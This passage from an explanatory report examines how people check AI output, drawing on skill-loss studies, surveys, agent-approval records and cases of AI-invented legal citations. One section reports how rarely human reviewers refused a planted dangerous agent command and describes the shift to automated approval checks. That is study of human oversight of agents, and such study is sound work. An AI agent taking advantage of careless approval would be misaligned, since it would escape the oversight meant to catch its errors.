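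People miss errors either because they don't check or because they check and don't recognize the error. Losing skill directly affects only recognition, but it can also affect whether people check, since someone who no longer knows which mistakes are likely won't know which test to run. In the coding-agent and mammogram studies described earlier, something other than skill often limited how many errors people caught, so slightly weaker skills might have made little difference. Skill loss would matter more where a check depends on knowing the subject, such as noticing that a summary has left out a standard exception.

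### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some loss of skill is harmless. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but calculators' answers are just as reliable. In the same set of letters, van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the watching to AI may spend more attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when nobody preserves the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

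AI can also expand what people can do. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work they couldn't do before. Many said they had learned new skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The colonoscopy study included only six doctors, and the developers were judging their own learning, which the Turkish students did badly. Still, AI can explain almost anything on request, so it probably teaches some people something.

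Losing a skill to AI matters least when checking does not use that skill. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact commands matters less when AI can supply them. But people often learn to check by doing the work they will later delegate. The programmers without AI became better at finding faults because they had made some and had to fix them. If a company reasonably decides that its staff no longer need to write such code, its newer staff might be unable to tell when the code is wrong a few years later.

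Comparing AI to calculators also makes AI look more reliable than it is. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so hardly anyone needs the skill to check it, but AI still makes errors that somebody has to catch.

### How much practice without AI is enough

Nobody knows how much unaided practice people need to keep their ability to check AI output. The most useful guidance comes from aviation. Drawing on older research, Casner and colleagues write that well-learned hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, while cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well people first learned them. Most of what people delegate to chatbots is cognitive, which suggests that writing one report a year without AI will not be enough, but does not establish whether people need to write one a month or one a week.

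The letters about the Polish study propose regular "AI-off" sessions for trainees and experienced doctors. Levartovsky and Kopylov acknowledge that the professional guidelines now being prepared rest on little evidence. In the flight simulations described earlier, people who took a task back every ten minutes did it as well as people who had never handed it over, but the simulations did not test gaps of weeks or months. The recovery between sessions in the news study and the results after AI in Norway offer some hope that people regain the skills they lose, or never lose much skill.

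Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible for a hospital, but a single doctor would have little chance of noticing from their own records that their detection rate had fallen from 30% to 25%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that fall requires about 1,250 procedures in each period, and most doctors in the Norwegian trial did around 100 per phase. Work with more informative results, such as an essay that someone can mark in detail, would need fewer cases.

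Whether practice is worth the time depends on how much it does for the catch rate. Suppose a person uses N outputs a week, each wrong with probability p, and an uncaught error costs L minutes. If practice keeps their catch rate higher by Δd than it would otherwise be, it saves

**N × p × Δd × L**

minutes a week. With 50 outputs, 2% of them wrong, a loss of 600 minutes per missed error and a catch rate 10 points higher, the saving is 60 minutes. Practice is then worthwhile if it takes less than an hour a week longer than delegating the same work. The sum leaves out the value of being able to work when the AI is unavailable, which is what most of the colonoscopy and pilot studies measured.

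No study has measured the effect of practice on the catch rate, so the 10 points are a guess. The example still shows why the habit is hard to keep up. If a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the same practice saves only 15 minutes a week, and a busy person has good reason to drop it. An employer may have reason to pay for it anyway, because a new employee who never practises will have no old skill to fall back on, and a company needs at least a few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

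## Surveys, usage records and reported failures

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can calculate what share of the errors people catch. In ordinary work nobody has a full list of the errors, so the evidence comes from surveys that ask people whether they check, companies' records of how people use AI, and mistakes that became public.

### What people say about checking

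In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 US adults. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked the AI's results, and got 890 usable answers.

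| What people said | Share of the 890 answers |
|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 75% |
| They always check | 13% |
| They check rarely or never | 24% |
| They compare the result with other sources | 25% |
| They check if the result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 11% |

The 75% may be too high because it includes 250 people who said little more than "yes", which could mean anything from a quick reread to an hour of research. The 25% is probably too low, because some of those 250 may also compare sources without having mentioned it. The 75% is at least not absurd. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people visited in an experiment, and 68% looked outside the chatbot at least once, though they had a search button right below the answer.

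Checking only when something looks wrong is a poor rule because it misses plausible errors. Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong and five of those look odd. Someone who checks only odd-looking answers can catch at most five of the 20 errors. Because every error they find looked odd and they never learn about the other 15, they may conclude that AI errors usually look odd.

People gave several reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things, and some said that checking would cancel out the time they had saved. Both reasons can be sound under the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing. Others trusted AI because it "has access to the entire internet", which is no reason to think a particular answer is right. One person had checked at first and grown more trusting with use. That trust may be justified if the checks were good and the AI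 has not changed since.

Some people said their work gave them a reason to check AI output, mentioning company rules, clients, and the embarrassment of passing on a mistake. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues as a rare earlier study of how people check AI in everyday settings. The workers Lee and colleagues surveyed also said they compared AI output with the sources it cited or with independent ones, but that a lack of time and other factors limited how critically they could think.

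Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, and the respondents disliked general reminders. They preferred advice to check the results, and some wanted to know how. But even specialists who know how to check sometimes don't. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) admit that one of their research groups used an AI tool for analysing cell images without looking into its validation, because it worked reasonably well. They also describe a 2026 case in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users knew not to trust AI blindly.

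The survey is also becoming dated. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polls in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026. Many of today's users had therefore not started when the survey took place.

### What conversation records show

Usage records don't depend on people's memories. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to look for 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January.

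About 12% of the conversations produced an app, a document, code or something similar. Users gave the AI more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the AI's reasoning.

One possible explanation is that finished-looking work discourages questions, as the experiments on fluency would suggest. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for these tasks, since the layout of a web page has no facts to get wrong, or that people may check the work elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

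The biggest gap in these records is checks made outside the chat. In the Google survey, people often said that they checked AI answers with a search engine, which the chat doesn't show. The sample of conversations also excluded those without several exchanges, so it would miss both someone who pastes the first answer straight into a report and someone who spends an hour comparing that answer with the sources.

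Anthropic advises people to "stay in the conversation", because users who kept refining the AI's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that refining leads to checking. Longer conversations give people more chances to question the AI, and people who care more about the result may do more refining and more questioning.

### Approving and interrupting agents

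Records of agent use contain more explicit decisions, because people approve actions, refuse them or stop the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied Claude Code, its programming agent. Blockchain News reports that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

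Automatic approval and interruptions can easily rise together, because people who let the agent run can't stop a bad action by refusing to approve it and have to interrupt instead. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer oversight. Part of the increase in automatic approval may also reflect people's preferences, since Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time and users had to change the setting themselves.

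Anthropic describes experienced users as intervening "only when needed". The records can't establish this, because they don't show when people should have intervened but didn't. If an agent used the wrong price list and nobody stopped it, the session would look like one where nothing went wrong.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click without reading. But if 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

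Anthropic supplied that missing information in a separate test with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, the test makes careless clicking a much more likely explanation for the 97%.

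Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent intends to do and comes before the work starts. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so future records will contain fewer human approvals to study.

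In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But all these figures come from one company's products, and a larger sample would still not show which outputs were wrong or what people did after closing the window.

### Invented cases in court

An advantage of reported failures is that someone has established the output was wrong. The best-known collection is a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started it in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

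Charlotin's database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Most of the lawyers' entries didn't identify the AI tool. ChatGPT was the most common among those that did, but about 30 to 40 entries named products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering, so people who use these tools still need to open the cited cases.

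The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI, and thinks there are relatively few cases.

Part of the decline may not be real, because cases can take months to reach the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at only 712, so about a quarter of the 944 must have been added after that. If a fifth of the third-quarter cases are still missing, the true figure for that quarter is 470, and cases did not fall from the first quarter to the third.

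### Who skipped the check, and who found the error

A recent English case shows how an invented citation can get past more than one person. It concerned a boy whom the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) was prosecuting over something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) sets out the sequence from the High Court's judgment:

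| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 21 | A senior prosecutor decided to continue the case and wrote down her reasons, citing a nonexistent judgment three times |
| April 27 | The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision |
| October 7 | The CPS sent the written reasons to the boy's lawyers, who then found the problem |
| October 29 | Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome |

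The prosecutor did not make the simple check of looking up the judgment in a database of real cases. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer produced during an internet search. If so, she may not have thought of herself as using AI, and a reminder to check chatbot output might not have come to mind.

*Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, points out that the CPS already required a person to check AI results. Evidently, neither this rule nor the second signature led anyone to look up the case. The boy's lawyers, who had a strong reason to examine the document, found the problem, and without the legal challenge the citation might still be in the file.

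The other side doesn't always find such errors in time, and some have reached the rulings of judges and arbitrators. Charlotin's database lists a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on invented cases in *Payne v. The State*, an entry from May 2026. Georgia's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

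Checking that a case exists is also not enough. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling of November 2026, a lawyer had cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), after the lawyer learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. To correct that account, he would have had to read the cases and compare them with his argument.

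The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa adds that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The training did not prevent this error, though one firm's experience can't show that such training is useless.

### Consultancy reports

Unlike court filings, consultancy reports usually have no opposing lawyer to check their citations. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG released a report on how organisations use AI agents. It withdrew the report in June 2026 after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

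GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the report and attributed the errors to AI. The report had 45 citations (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). Opening them all would have taken an employee perhaps a day, and asking each organisation to confirm what the report claimed about it would have taken a few emails. The organisations could see the mistakes immediately because they knew how they used AI. Most other readers lacked that knowledge, and the report stayed in circulation for about eight months.

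The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes errors similar to KPMG's in PwC's marketing reports. According to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025), a health report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian provincial government cited several nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. A reader who recognised a researcher's name could easily have assumed the study was real, much as people accept Moses in the question about the Ark.

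A dispute in New Zealand involves errors that are much harder to trace to AI. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) reports the Wellington mayor's claim that AI wrote "large chunks" of a Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The errors included staff counted twice and $21.5 million in overstated expenses. Someone has to recount from the payroll to find such mistakes, because looking up citations won't reveal them. People also count things twice without AI, so the errors don't establish how the report was written.

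The public record of AI errors probably overrepresents those that are easy to spot and trace to AI. An invented court case is easy to disprove and looks like the work of AI, so it gets into databases and newspapers. A wrong total in a spreadsheet looks like an ordinary mistake, and even someone who finds it may never learn that it came from AI.

Deloitte said in the small print of its Wellington report that the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on the report for decisions. This left some of the checking to the council, even though it had presumably paid for the report in order to rely on it.

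### What each kind of evidence leaves out

| Evidence | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Checks that people remember and mention | How thorough the checks were and what they found |
| Usage records | Questions, approvals and interruptions inside one product | Checks made elsewhere, and whether the output was right |
| Reported failures | Errors that got through and that someone exposed | Errors caught before use, and errors nobody has found |

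An audit can find errors that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million citations in 2.5 million scientific papers for nonexistent references, and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of those from 2025. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of such errors. Charlotin's 2,334 court cases, by contrast, came to light only because a judge or an opponent noticed something and a court wrote about it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. Lee suspects that many more remain hidden, because lower courts often don't publish their decisions.

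But even Yin's audit doesn't include the invented references that authors removed before submitting their papers. Without the number of successful checks, a count of failures says very little about how well people check. Suppose two law firms each have 20 wrong citations reach a court:

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Citations supplied by AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong citations | 200 | 25 |
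| Caught before filing | 180 | 5 |
| Reached the court | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |

The firms look identical from outside, but the first is far better at checking AI output, while the second has a better AI. If the second firm starts using AI for work where the AI makes more mistakes, the firm's failures will rise much faster than its past record suggests.

The same uncertainty affects the apparent fall in court cases. If V is the number of AI outputs, p the share that are wrong, d the catch rate and s the share of missed errors that someone exposes, the number of reported failures is

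**V × p × (1 − d) × s.**

Charlotin attributes the lower count to a fall in p. The count would also fall if frightened lawyers had started looking up their cases, which would raise d. Either change would be good news, but the count could also have fallen because obvious fakes had given way to subtler errors that opponents don't notice, which would lower s.

V has probably risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Reported cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If AI use in court filings rose by 20% over the same period, reported cases per use fell by about a third. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which of the other three quantities changed.

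A firm could estimate how well its staff check AI output by keeping the AI's drafts. Comparing the drafts with the final versions shows how many errors staff corrected, and auditing a random sample of the final versions gives an estimate of how many they missed. Suppose the first firm has recorded 180 corrections, then audits 500 of its 10,000 filed citations and finds one error. This suggests about 20 missed errors in all and a catch rate of 90%. But an estimate based on a single error is imprecise, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. The firm would need to audit several thousand citations to narrow that range much.
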